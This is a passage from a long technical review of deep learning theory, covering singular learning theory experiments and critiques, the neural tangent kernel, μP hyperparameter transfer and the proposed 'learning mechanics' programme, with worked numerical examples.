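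The formulas don't predict the measured fall in λ during grokking. For the memorising solution, they give at most $\tfrac12pK$, or 27,136, which is lower than the value for the generalising solution. The comparison is unfair because the memorising formula treats the input weights as frozen. The generalising solution might also use fewer distinct neurons than the network contains, which Cullen and colleagues allow for, but it would have to use fewer than 344 of the 1,024 for its value to drop below 27,136.

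The same experiment compared $\hat\lambda$ with the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. The two moved together until the end of grokking, after which $\hat\lambda$ kept falling and the sum rose. Cullen and colleagues conclude that curvature alone doesn't capture a solution's complexity, but the result shows this only for the sum of curvatures. Even without a singularity, the sum can rise while the number of directions in which the loss changes appreciably falls. If two curvatures change from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.0001, for example, the sum rises from 2 to about 10, while the number of such directions falls from two to one.

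Lakkapragada tested a prediction, borrowed from the chemistry of reaction rates, that the logarithm of the time to grok depends linearly on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked. The slope had the expected sign, but the fit was weak. In a second task with 60 very small networks, the slope changed sign depending on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada calls that result inconclusive. In chemistry the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states rather than on the difference in free energy between them, and Lakkapragada leaves measuring such barriers to future work. The paper also mentions an unpublished test in which a network meant to memorise a sine wave had a lower $\hat\lambda$ than one meant to generalise.

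### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how a network would respond to a small shift in its training data. The term comes from physics, where a magnetic susceptibility is the change in a material's magnetisation per unit of applied field. Let $h$ control the mix of data, and let $\phi$ be some property of the parameters, such as the loss when only one attention head is allowed to vary. Then

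$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi]\approx-\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\phi,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\Big)$$

The method is practical because researchers can calculate the covariance from samples around one trained network, without retraining on the new data mix. Suppose they randomly perturb one attention head, and the loss on computer code rises more than average whenever the overall loss rises. The susceptibility to code is then negative, which means that more code in the training data would constrain that head more tightly.

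Garrett Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated susceptibilities for all 16 heads of the small language model and looked for the main patterns in the results. The second-largest pattern linked repeated phrases in the text to the induction circuit. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" once, this circuit raises the probability of "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) went on to make a prediction in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They generated 16-by-16 grids in which each site was occupied with probability $h$ and otherwise empty, then kept only those with an unbroken path of occupied sites from bottom to top. A transformer with 15 million parameters learned to generate such grids one site at a time.

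The overall susceptibility mostly showed how well the model had adjusted to different values of $h$, so the team isolated the contribution of critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to exist, given the sites already generated. This contribution was positive throughout and largest at low $h$, which they took to mean that sparse grids are better for learning about paths. They then retrained the model on data biased towards low or high $h$. As predicted, it learned to produce paths faster from sparse grids and more slowly from dense ones. Simpler measures, such as the loss and the size of its gradient, didn't show this as cleanly, although the alignment between two gradients showed some of the same structure.

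In their other experiment, a transformer predicted the motion of colliding particles. Hitchcock and colleagues measured the susceptibility of its attention heads to collision force and found that it changed from positive to negative just as the model learned to handle collisions. The susceptibility of the whole network showed no clear change of sign. They acknowledge that they didn't systematically study how much their results depend on the sampler's settings.

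### Patterning: choosing data to shape a network

George Wang and Daniel Murfet work at Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. Their paper *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to work out which data would produce a desired structure. This reverses the usual approach, in which researchers ask what structure a given dataset has produced.

Let $dh$ list small changes in the weight given to each piece of training data, and let $d\mu$ list the resulting changes in the network's measured structure. The susceptibilities form a matrix $\chi$ that connects the two:

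$$d\mu=\chi\,dh\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

The pseudoinverse $\chi^\dagger$ gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired change in structure, or comes as close as possible. For example, if one extra unit of poetry changes a structure by 0.5 and no other data affect it, changing it by 1 takes two extra units. If no data affect the structure, reweighting the data can't change it.

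Wang and Murfet first targeted the induction circuit in the small language model. They scored each token by how strongly it was linked to the circuit, using the pattern that Baker and colleagues had found. They then retrained the model with the highest-scoring tokens counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times in the loss, using four random seeds for each setting. They predicted that removing these tokens from the loss would delay or prevent the circuit's formation and that giving them extra weight would speed it up.

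Both predictions held. Without the tokens, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With extra weight on the tokens, the heads formed earlier and were stronger, and models at the highest weight often had three induction heads rather than the usual one or sometimes two. Some unrelated structure also changed, including how the models responded to numbers and parts of words.

This is a real intervention, but the result isn't very surprising, because under any theory a network that is never rewarded for predicting repeated phrases is unlikely to develop a circuit for them. A useful comparison would be to choose the tokens with a simple text search for repeated phrases and see whether choosing them by susceptibilities works any better.

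The second experiment is a better test because two different rules fit its training data perfectly. The task is to decide whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested, like "(())". A network can learn the Nested rule, or it can learn Equal-Count, which only checks that there are as many opening as closing parentheses. The sequence "())(" passes Equal-Count but isn't correctly nested. The training data leave out all such sequences, so testing a network on them reveals which rule it has learned. Accuracy on this test is close to 1 for Nested and close to 0 for Equal-Count.

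When two solutions have equal loss, the free energy expansion favours the one with lower λ. So Wang and Murfet looked for training sequences that would raise λ for one rule and leave the other alone. They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and found two informative kinds of sequence:

- **Almost nested** sequences are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. These should raise λ for Nested.
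- **Almost equal** sequences have two parentheses too many of one kind, and closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for most of their length. These should raise λ for Equal-Count.

Both rules reject all of these sequences, so adding them to the training data doesn't directly show a network which rule to learn. The team made one new dataset enriched with each kind of sequence, estimated λ for 15 existing networks on each dataset, and then trained 100 new networks on each.

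| Training data | Predicted effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on the revealing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | – | – | 0.310 |
| more almost nested | rises for Nested | rises for Nested, hardly changes for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| more almost equal | rises for Equal-Count | falls for both, much more for Nested | 0.497 |

With more sequences that were almost nested, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as predicted. With more sequences that were almost equal, more networks learned Nested, also as predicted, but the predicted mechanism was wrong. λ for Equal-Count was predicted to rise but fell, and Nested became more common because its λ fell further.

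Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. Another possible reason is that the susceptibility in the equation describes how the old loss responds when the data shift, while λ on the new dataset depends on the new loss. In a bowl-shaped valley, doubling the curvature halves the quantity based on the old loss but leaves λ at 1/2 per direction. The two can therefore change differently even when the change in the data is small.

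The result also fits a simpler explanation. An almost equal sequence only narrowly fails if the network counts, but clearly fails if it checks nesting, so an engineer might have guessed that such sequences would encourage nesting. Wang and Murfet found them through susceptibilities, though, and the method might also work where intuition gives no guidance, which would be a more valuable test.

The spread of outcomes is harder to reconcile with Bayesian learning. Ignoring constants, a difference of 1 in λ with 10,000 examples should give posterior odds of 10,000 to 1, so nearly every network should learn the same rule unless the two values of λ are almost equal. Nearly every network did learn the same rule with one dataset, but the other two datasets gave a mixture of rules. The random starting weights and the order of the data presumably also affect which rule a network learns. Wang and Murfet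 describe the link between ordinary training and the posterior as a hypothesis that their experiments support but don't prove.

### Vaintrob's criticism

The calculations behind patterning don't require a singularity. The covariance formula holds for any smooth posterior, including one around an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum. Vaintrob makes this point about the whole field in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025). Vaintrob admires the experiments but thinks they measure thermodynamic quantities, such as free energy, susceptibility and heat capacity (Vaintrob's name for $\hat\lambda$), which exist whether or not Watanabe's expansion describes the network. On this view, researchers are wrong to treat a successful measurement as confirmation that singularities explain it.

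One argument is that exact singularities are fragile. The earlier valley, $w_1^2$, has $\lambda=1/2$. A small imperfection that changes it to $w_1^2+0.000001\,w_2^2$ turns it into a very long bowl with $\lambda=1$. With both weights between −1 and 1, the estimator gives 0.50 when $n\beta$ is 10,000, 0.75 when it is a million and 1.00 when it is 100 million. Real networks have many such imperfections, for example because they approximate smooth curves with a limited number of neurons. Almost any small change to a singular loss removes the singularity, except where it comes from exact symmetries built into the network's design. Vaintrob considers the effect of those symmetries comparatively small.

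The valley is still a good approximation here up to about $n\beta=100{,}000$, because the two curvatures differ by a factor of a million. Vaintrob accepts that such approximations sometimes work, but they require a clear gap between the directions that matter and the rest.

Vaintrob's other general argument, like one of Skalse's, concerns the limit of infinite data. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee that the expansion holds grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. For example, suppose the loss is $(w_1w_2\cdots w_d)^2$, with every weight between −1 and 1. A typical setting has a loss of roughly $e^{-2d}$, so it takes about $e^{2d}$ observations to distinguish it from a perfect one. That is about 500 million for 10 weights and $2\times10^{17}$ for 20. With 10 weights and a million observations, the two penalty terms in the expansion add up to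 about −17 nats. The true penalty can't be negative, so the constant that the expansion leaves out must outweigh the terms it includes.

Vaintrob doesn't claim that the worst case always happens, and offers two examples in which the singular prediction fails at realistic amounts of data.

**Modular addition.** Vaintrob cites a paper that analyzes modular addition with mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the interactions among many parts with their average effect. In this account, each neuron's weights are like an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and the network answers correctly because the errors of many neurons average out. The leading part of the free energy is then a fixed amount per neuron. This amount comes from an integral over the distribution and can be irrational, whereas λ must be rational. According to Vaintrob, experiments confirm the mean-field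 predictions, which should hold until the number of examples becomes exponential in the number of neurons.

Cullen and colleagues later found that $\hat\lambda$ grows in proportion to width, which fits this account and their own equally well. Their formula for λ reflects only a scaling symmetry for each neuron, the kind of built-in effect that Vaintrob sets aside.

**Low-rank factorisation.** Engineers often save memory by approximating a large weight matrix as the product of two thinner ones. The quality of the approximation depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. (A singular value is not a singularity.) The theory makes a non-trivial prediction if some singular values are exactly zero and the rest are large compared with $1/\sqrt n$. But Vaintrob reports that most singular values in trained networks follow a power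 law $s_i=i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.5.

With $\alpha=0.4$, the 1st value is 1, the 100th is 0.1585, the 101st is 0.1579 and the 1,000th is 0.063. To apply the theory, an analyst has to choose a cutoff and treat everything below it as zero. A cutoff after the 100th value would keep 0.1585 but treat 0.1579 as zero. Vaintrob compared the exact free energy with the singular approximation and found that the approximation doesn't give the right power law. The post omits much of this calculation, and Vaintrob concedes that factorising one matrix may be a poor model of learning in general, or that the values outside the power law may matter more.

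### Replies and related defences

Neither Murfet nor Hoogland seems to have published a direct reply, but their collaborator Carroll addressed related points in an earlier exchange with another critic. Carroll called it "an indisputable fact" that Watanabe proved the central role of singularities in Bayesian generalisation, while accepting that the relation to gradient descent was an open question. Vaintrob doesn't dispute the theorem, but questions whether real networks are in the range where it applies. Like Vaintrob, Murfet considers this an experimental question.

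A better defence is that the programme needs only degeneracy, a broader idea. Murfet told Filan that degeneracy means any case where different parameters give the same function, and that how different kinds of degeneracy trade off is central to the theory. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland describes Bayesian learning as an idealisation of training, so researchers have to test its predictions on real networks. Hoogland also compares the learning coefficient to the length of a program. All of this could still hold if the degeneracy in real networks is only approximate. But this defence weakens the case for λ, because the theorem that makes λ the right measure of degeneracy assumes that the degeneracy is exact.

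Hitchcock and Hoogland provide the best evidence on the other side. They show that samplers can recover the effect of true singularities in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, so size alone doesn't make the theory useless. Kurumadani adds that in some models a formula for ordinary points on the set of perfect solutions gives values far from the known learning coefficient, so theorists can't ignore the singular points. However, Hitchcock and Hoogland placed their networks exactly on perfect solutions, and Vaintrob's objection is that training on real data doesn't lead to such points.

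### What would show that singularities matter?

If a singularity controls the measurement, $\hat\lambda$ should level off at a value calculated beforehand as $n\beta$ increases, and that value should differ from what curvature alone would give. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) ran a version of this test on the language model Pythia-1B. It measured 144 components, including attention heads, at 154 points in training, on the task of closing nested brackets.

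Ji and colleagues first found that standard sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the draws no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained network. When they restricted the draws to settings that preserved the predictions, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. With small disturbances, it matched the curvature approximation to within 0.04%. Even at a fairly high inverse temperature, the next correction was typically only 0.03% of the estimate.

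The estimate also didn't level off. Over a hundredfold increase in inverse temperature, it grew roughly as the 0.6th power, or by a factor of about 16. This would be expected if the curvatures decline smoothly with no gap, so that more directions count toward the estimate as the measurement becomes more sensitive. Vaintrob had written that $\hat\lambda$ doesn't level off as the theory predicts it should, and these results support that claim for one model and one task.

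Even so, at the end of training, components with a higher $\hat\lambda$ tended to be those whose removal changed the model's predictions most, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The geometry of the loss can therefore be informative about how a network works even when singularities play no role, although the relationship may not hold across tasks.

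A defender could answer that Ji and colleagues estimated λ by changing mostly one component at a time, while the important degeneracies may involve coordinated changes across many components. A more decisive experiment would use a task whose λ can be calculated in advance and is well below the value that curvature and parameter counts give. Researchers would train networks on the task normally, rather than setting the parameters by hand, and check whether $\hat\lambda$ levels off at the calculated value over a wide range of $n\beta$. They would then find or construct pairs of solutions with the same loss and curvatures but different λ, and test whether training ends more often at the one with lower λ. If so, singularities could explain the preference but curvature could not.

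## Infinite-width limits and the programme called learning mechanics

Singular learning theory studies a fixed network as the amount of data grows, while work on infinite-width limits fixes the data and widens the network. In 2018 this work led to an exact account of how a very wide network trains, from its random starting weights to its final predictions. The account does not describe most networks that people use, but the search for a better limit produced a method for choosing learning rates that is now common in training large language models.

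### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose a training step raises a network's output for one photograph of a frog. The same step will also change the output for other photographs, usually more for similar ones. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are linked in this way:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, and each gradient lists how much the output would change if each parameter moved slightly. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, used it to describe training without tracking individual parameters. With squared error, very small steps and $N$ training examples, the output for any input changes at the rate

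$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}K_t(x,x_i)\,\big(y_i-f_t(x_i)\big)$$

The term in brackets is the current error on example $i$. With one training example whose output is 1 too low and whose kernel value with a new input is 0.6, a step of size 0.1 raises the output for the new input by about 0.06.

This equation holds for any network, but it is hard to use because the kernel changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that under one way of scaling the weights, the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant during training and does not depend on the random starting weights.

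A network without nonlinearities shows why. Let

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_iw_ix$$

where all the weights start as random numbers of typical size 1. To raise the output at $x=1$ by 1, gradient descent moves each weight by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. That is 0.05 for 100 neurons and 0.005 for 10,000. The output still changes by 1 because thousands of tiny movements add up. But no single weight moves far enough to alter the gradients, so the kernel stays the same. The network's features, meaning the quantities that its hidden neurons compute, also stay almost as they were at the start.

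With a fixed kernel, training becomes kernel regression, an older statistical method that predicts from similarities to the training examples. Averaged over random starts, the fully trained network's prediction is

$$f_\infty(x)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,y$$

where $X$ and $y$ are the training inputs and labels. The theory also predicts the speed of learning. The error splits into components, and each one shrinks as $e^{-r_it}$ at a rate $r_i$ that depends only on the kernel and the inputs. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues calculated the three highest rates as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. At a learning rate (step size) of 1, the error in these components should halve after about 15, 640 and 890 steps.

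Jacot and colleagues tested this by giving networks a target that differed from the starting function only in the second component. In the infinite-width limit, the output should move towards the target in a straight line at the predicted rate. Of the networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 neurons per layer, the wider ones came closer to this prediction. The narrower ones learned faster than predicted, probably because their kernels grew during training. The theory could have failed this test, since they didn't fit the predicted curve to the training runs.

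Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that such a network behaves like its linearisation, which treats the output as a linear function of the parameters around their starting values. The difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ as the width $n$ grows. They found close agreement in a network with 2,048 neurons per layer trained on 256 photographs, and in a residual network (a common type of image classifier) that was much wider than usual and trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They suggested that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might behave this way.

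Their work is also relevant to the earlier question of whether gradient descent resembles drawing parameters from a Bayesian posterior. In the infinite-width limit, theorists can calculate the exact distribution of predictions that each method produces. Lee and colleagues found the two distributions similar, with noticeable differences, and showed that when all layers are trained, gradient descent does not generally sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

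### Practical networks learn features

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that the frozen features have little to do with neural networks or their size. For almost any smooth model whose output starts near zero, multiplying that output by a large number makes tiny parameter changes enough to fit the data. The model then behaves like its linearisation, a behaviour they called lazy training.

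In an expanded version of the paper, they trained two widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with the output multiplied by ten million:

| Network | Training | Accuracy on training set | Accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | normal | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet | lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11 | normal | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11 | lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |

The lazy networks didn't even fit their training data, so slow optimisation explains part of the gap. Another team had reached 77.4% with a linearised network designed to avoid this problem. That is still well below the normal networks, and below two older methods with fixed features, which reached 82.3% and 84.2%.

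A comparison of learning speeds depends less on such details. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022, *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*) measured how quickly test error fell as they added training data, using small synthetic images of dogs and horses. The error scaled as n^(−0.307) for the real network and n^(−0.213) for its infinite-width kernel, where n is the number of training examples. To halve its error, the network therefore needs about 10 times as much data, and the kernel about 26 times.

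Vyas and colleagues used the scaling under which networks provably turn into the kernel method as width grows, so a wide enough network had to lose its advantage. They saw this loss begin. With a fixed training set, extra width first improved performance and then worsened it, moving it towards that of the infinite network. The theorem applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice the width is nearly always much smaller. Vyas and colleagues don't claim that every dataset and design behaves this way, but their examples are enough to refute the idea that practical networks are generally close to this limit.

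The theorems in *Neural Tangent Kernel* still hold, but the hypothesis that they describe ordinary training failed. It failed because, as *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains, the architecture fixes the kernel's features before the network sees any data. If those features suit the task poorly, the network needs far more examples than a network that can change its features. The kernel is still useful in narrower settings. Simon and colleagues mention methods that trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples, and evidence that fine-tuning (further training of a finished language model) is nearly linear.

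### A limit in which features change

If we replace the divisor $\sqrt n$ with $n$ in the small network above and raise the learning rate to compensate, the output starts close to zero. Raising the output by 1 then requires each weight to move by about half its typical size, however wide the network is, so the features change even in the infinite-width limit.

Yang and Hu (2020) generalised this to deep networks in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. They studied parameterisations, the rules for how starting weights and learning rates depend on width. They proved that, within a broad family, every rule that lets the network learn while keeping its outputs bounded leads to either a fixed kernel or feature learning, but not both. They also proposed the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, in which every layer's features change as much as possible while staying stable.

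Standard settings don't achieve this because they use one learning rate for all layers. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) illustrates the problem using a network with one input, $n$ hidden neurons and one output. After one training step under standard settings, the change in the output weights affects the result about $n$ times as much as the change in the input weights. With 10,000 neurons, a learning rate large enough for the input weights makes the output explode, while one small enough for the output weights barely trains the input weights. μP uses separate learning rates so that both layers contribute equally at any width.

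For Adam, the type of optimiser that most language models use, the main rules are:

| When the width doubles | Standard | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting variance of output weights | halves | falls to a quarter |
| Learning rate for input weights | unchanged | unchanged |
| Learning rate for hidden weights | unchanged | halves |
| Learning rate for output weights | unchanged | halves |

### From small models to large ones

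The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose before training. Finding a good value usually takes many runs, which is too expensive for the largest models. With μP, engineers can search for a good value on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

Yang and colleagues explain the idea with a sum of $n$ random numbers, whose typical size grows as $\sqrt n$. The goal is to multiply the sum by a constant $c$ that brings its typical size to 1. The best $c$ is 0.1 for 100 numbers and 0.01 for 10,000, so copying it from the small problem to the large one fails. But if $c$ is written as $\alpha/\sqrt n$, the best $\alpha$ is 1 in both cases. μP rewrites the hyperparameters of a network in a similar way.

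They first trained small networks on CIFAR-10. Under standard settings, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. With μP it stayed about the same. They then moved to language:

- **Translation.** They tuned a model with 4 million parameters and copied the settings to one with 40 million. Over 25 repeats, the median score was 35.33, compared with 35.00 when they spent the same computation on tuning the larger model directly.
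- **BERT-large.** They tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters and used the best on this 350-million-parameter language model. Its test loss was 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. The whole search cost about as much as training BERT-large once.
- **GPT-3.** They copied settings from a model with 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion. The search cost 7% as much as training the large model, whose validation loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with the original settings.

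In the translation and BERT tests, copying the settings without μP made training diverge. In the GPT-3 comparison, some of the μP model's improvement may have come from other differences between the models. The new baseline used a different form of attention by mistake, and the μP model used more precise arithmetic to avoid numerical problems. The μP model did worse than the baseline on one test, predicting the last word of a passage after seeing a few examples.

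Still, this is a novel prediction in a strong sense. Theorists derived the scaling from a requirement on infinitely wide networks, then found that it kept the best learning rate stable in networks of ordinary size. Engineers had no general reason to expect that particular scaling to work.

### Why does transfer work so well?

The infinite-width argument doesn't fully explain the result. If a limit exists, both the best learning rate and the trained function must converge as the width grows. For transfer to be useful, the learning rate has to converge at a much smaller width than the function does. Otherwise, a small model wide enough to have the right learning rate would already perform as well as the large one, and there would be no reason to train the large one. Yang and colleagues called this earlier convergence a theoretical puzzle and left it open.

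*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate converges as width grows, but only for deep linear networks. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) describes synthetic problems in which a limit exists but transfer saves little computation, so the limit alone can't explain why transfer works well in practice. It conjectures that the best learning rate depends on a few directions of movement during training, and that these change little once the network is moderately wide. Experiments with common optimisers are consistent with this conjecture.

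Other work suggests that transfer depends on details outside the original theory, such as weight decay. Weight decay usually shrinks the weights at every step by an amount proportional to the learning rate. μP lowers the learning rate for hidden weights in wide networks, so it also weakens their decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that language models with up to a billion parameters needed a version of weight decay that doesn't depend on the learning rate for transfer to work. Over a long training run, this decay overrides μP's scaling of the updates. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research finding that μP helps mainly early in training unless engineers adjust the decay.

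Much of the recipe may also be unnecessary. μP for transformers differs from one standard set of rules in four ways, and *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) tests all 16 combinations of these differences. The embedding layer turns tokens into lists of numbers. Keeping its learning rate from shrinking as the network gets wider almost matched the full recipe by itself. This fits Yang and colleagues' diagnosis that wide networks undertrain their input weights, but it also means that a much simpler rule could have produced most of the benefit, at least in these experiments.

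Engineers still use and extend the method. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* calls μP a "cornerstone" of efficient large-scale training, despite criticizing it. Researchers have applied μP to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *GQA-μP* (2026) adapts it to grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting attention heads share some calculations. The variance of the learning rate across model sizes was 1.34 with standard settings and 0.048 with μP.

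### A mechanics of learning

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues used this history as part of a case that a broader theory is emerging. Their fourteen authors include Arthur Jacot, who co-wrote the neural tangent kernel paper. They call the theory learning mechanics, because it would describe how training moves a network through the space of possible parameters, much as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects. They offer five kinds of evidence and acknowledge a gap in each:

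| Evidence | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with exact solutions | deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first | a general solvable model of deep, nonlinear learning |
| Simplifying limits | infinite width, with fixed or changing features | proof that practical networks approximate an infinite one |
| Simple empirical laws | loss falls as a power of model size, data or computation | a theory that reliably predicts the powers in advance |
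| Rules for hyperparameters | μP | a full explanation of why transfer works at ordinary widths |
| Behaviour common to many systems | different models form similar internal representations | agreement on how to measure similarity |

The theory would mostly describe aggregate quantities. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and Simon and colleagues hope to predict properties such as a network's loss without following each weight. One such quantity is sharpness, the loss's largest curvature in any direction. In a bowl with curvature $h$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from the bottom by $1-\eta h$. If $\eta=0.1$ and $h=19$, the factor is −0.9, so the parameters overshoot the bottom but get closer to it. If $h=21$, the factor is −1.1, and they move further away. The boundary between these two cases is $h=2/\eta$,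 which is 20 here.

When networks train on the full dataset at every step, their sharpness typically rises to about this boundary, $2/\eta$, and stays there, rather than remaining well below it or causing training to fail. Theorists can now explain that the rise stops because the oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions. They don't have a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks. Simon and colleagues also warn that most aggregate quantities follow no simple law, so part of the work is finding the ones that do.

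They want the theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. By "humble" they mean that theorists should state where the theory stops working, and they expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks. Humility is a sensible goal, and the neural tangent kernel shows why it matters. But it only prevents overreach if theorists state the limits before predictions fail. Otherwise they could dismiss any failed prediction as a special case.

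The "Discretization Hypothesis", one of Simon and colleagues' central ideas, treats practical networks as rough approximations to infinite ones, so that being finite saves computation but usually makes performance worse. They say that a general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would count against it. Vyas and colleagues' networks did best at a moderate width, but they used the scaling that freezes features. When Yang and colleagues trained GPT-3-style models with μP at widths from 256 to 32,768, the wider ones matched or beat the narrower ones almost throughout training. The harm from extra width therefore seems to come from the choice of scaling, so it doesn't refute the hypothesis.

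### Do different networks converge?

If very different networks learned the same things, a theory could ignore many details of their design. Simon and colleagues cite image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They also cite findings that the representations of language and vision models grow more alike as the models improve. Some researchers think all such models are approaching one "Platonic" representation of the world.

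However, whether networks are "more alike" depends on the measure. Suppose one network places six concepts along a line in the order cat, dog, car, truck, rose, tulip, with a small gap within each pair and a large gap between pairs. Another uses the order cat, dog, rose, tulip, car, truck. Every concept has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so they agree perfectly on a measure based on nearest neighbours. They differ on a measure based on all the distances, because cat is closer to car than to rose in the first network and closer to rose than to car in the second.

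According to Simon and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that the apparent convergence depends crucially on which measure of similarity researchers choose. This finding doesn't affect the identical pictures, since they concern outputs. But the broader claim about representations can't support a theory until its proponents specify which kind of similarity should increase, and for which models. Simon and colleagues list this as an open problem.

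### Usefulness and the role of data

*Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the paper but finds its title too ambitious. The reviewer thinks Simon and colleagues argue more convincingly that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer writes that the field has so far mainly explained results that were already known. Engineers who spoke to the reviewer had not found this kind of academic theory useful for large language models.

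The reviewer accepts μP as an exception, but argues that people could have found the same rules by experiment or with simple toy models. This argument has some merit, since Yang and colleagues' own example with one input and one output already shows the imbalance between layers, and a single change to the embedding layer gives most of the benefit. But a rule that is easy to derive afterwards may still be hard to find, and researchers found this one by studying infinite networks. The success is good evidence that such limits can suggest useful rules, but weaker evidence that practical networks are close to an infinite limit, because the simpler derivations don't need that assumption.

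The reviewer's other main objection is that learning mechanics wouldn't reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it couldn't be used to audit one rigorously. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and compare mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the working parts inside trained networks, to biology. They hope learning mechanics will give interpretability firmer foundations. It might do so by explaining when a network's features correspond to directions in its activity.

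*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, a series of posts, argues in its summary that classical learning theory takes the wrong limits and that a better theory will probably build on singular learning theory. Simon and colleagues see singular learning theory as a different set of tools for the same goal.

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* concludes instead that the field lacks a theory of data. In the commenter's view, deep learning theory is already impressive, so its failure to explain the most advanced language models suggests that the important complexity lies elsewhere. Similarly, understanding single neurons helps neuroscientists by showing how much of a brain's behaviour must come from its larger organisation. The commenter adds that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet engine, but nobody knows how to derive this from the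 loss functions of the three tasks.

The reviewer answers first that theorists already had sophisticated mathematics in 2016, and it failed too. The random-label experiment of that year had already shown that a theory of generalisation must refer to what the network is asked to learn, so the reviewer gives a further decade of theory little credit for the same lesson. Second, the reviewer doubts that the sophistication was necessary, since simple toy models of how networks pack many features into few neurons led to tools that at least one leading AI company uses. Third, the reviewer questions why a theory of data would be useful if theories of learning haven't been. Generalisation also depends on the learner, since no amount of data would let an object such as a rock generalise.

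Simon and colleagues think that both theories are necessary, and the neural tangent kernel supports this view in the one regime where theorists can do the calculation. In that regime, the architecture and the inputs determine how quickly the network learns each component of a function, and the labels determine which components it must learn. Real labels often depend heavily on the fast components. Random labels are spread over all of them, including the many slow ones, so a network can eventually fit them without learning anything that helps on new examples. Theorists can use this to predict the error on new data quite accurately when the network's features stay fixed, but they have no comparably general calculation for networks that learn their own features.

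## Mappings between physics and deep learning

Theorists who study very wide networks borrow mathematics from physics without claiming that training is itself a physical process. Some physicists have gone further and argued that deep learning is a form of renormalisation, or that learning has its own laws of thermodynamics.

Claimed mappings between physics and deep learning conflate three relations that should be kept separate: identical equations, analogy and shared mechanism. A weight on a spring and a simple electrical circuit can obey the same equation, so a solution for one also solves the other, even though their mechanisms differ. Traffic jams only roughly resemble waves in a fluid, but the analogy is useful if it suggests experiments that work. Only a shared mechanism supports predictions about the effects of intervening in a system. For example, gravity pulls back both a playground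 swing and a clock's pendulum, so weaker gravity would slow both.

### Renormalisation and the exact mapping

Renormalisation tracks how the description of a system changes as the scale gets coarser. For example, suppose a row of eight pixels has brightness 6, 4, 6, 4, 2, 0, 2, 0. Averaging neighbouring pairs gives 5, 5, 1, 1, and averaging again gives 5, 1. The first step removes the pixel-to-pixel alternation, but the difference between the bright half and the dark half remains after both steps.

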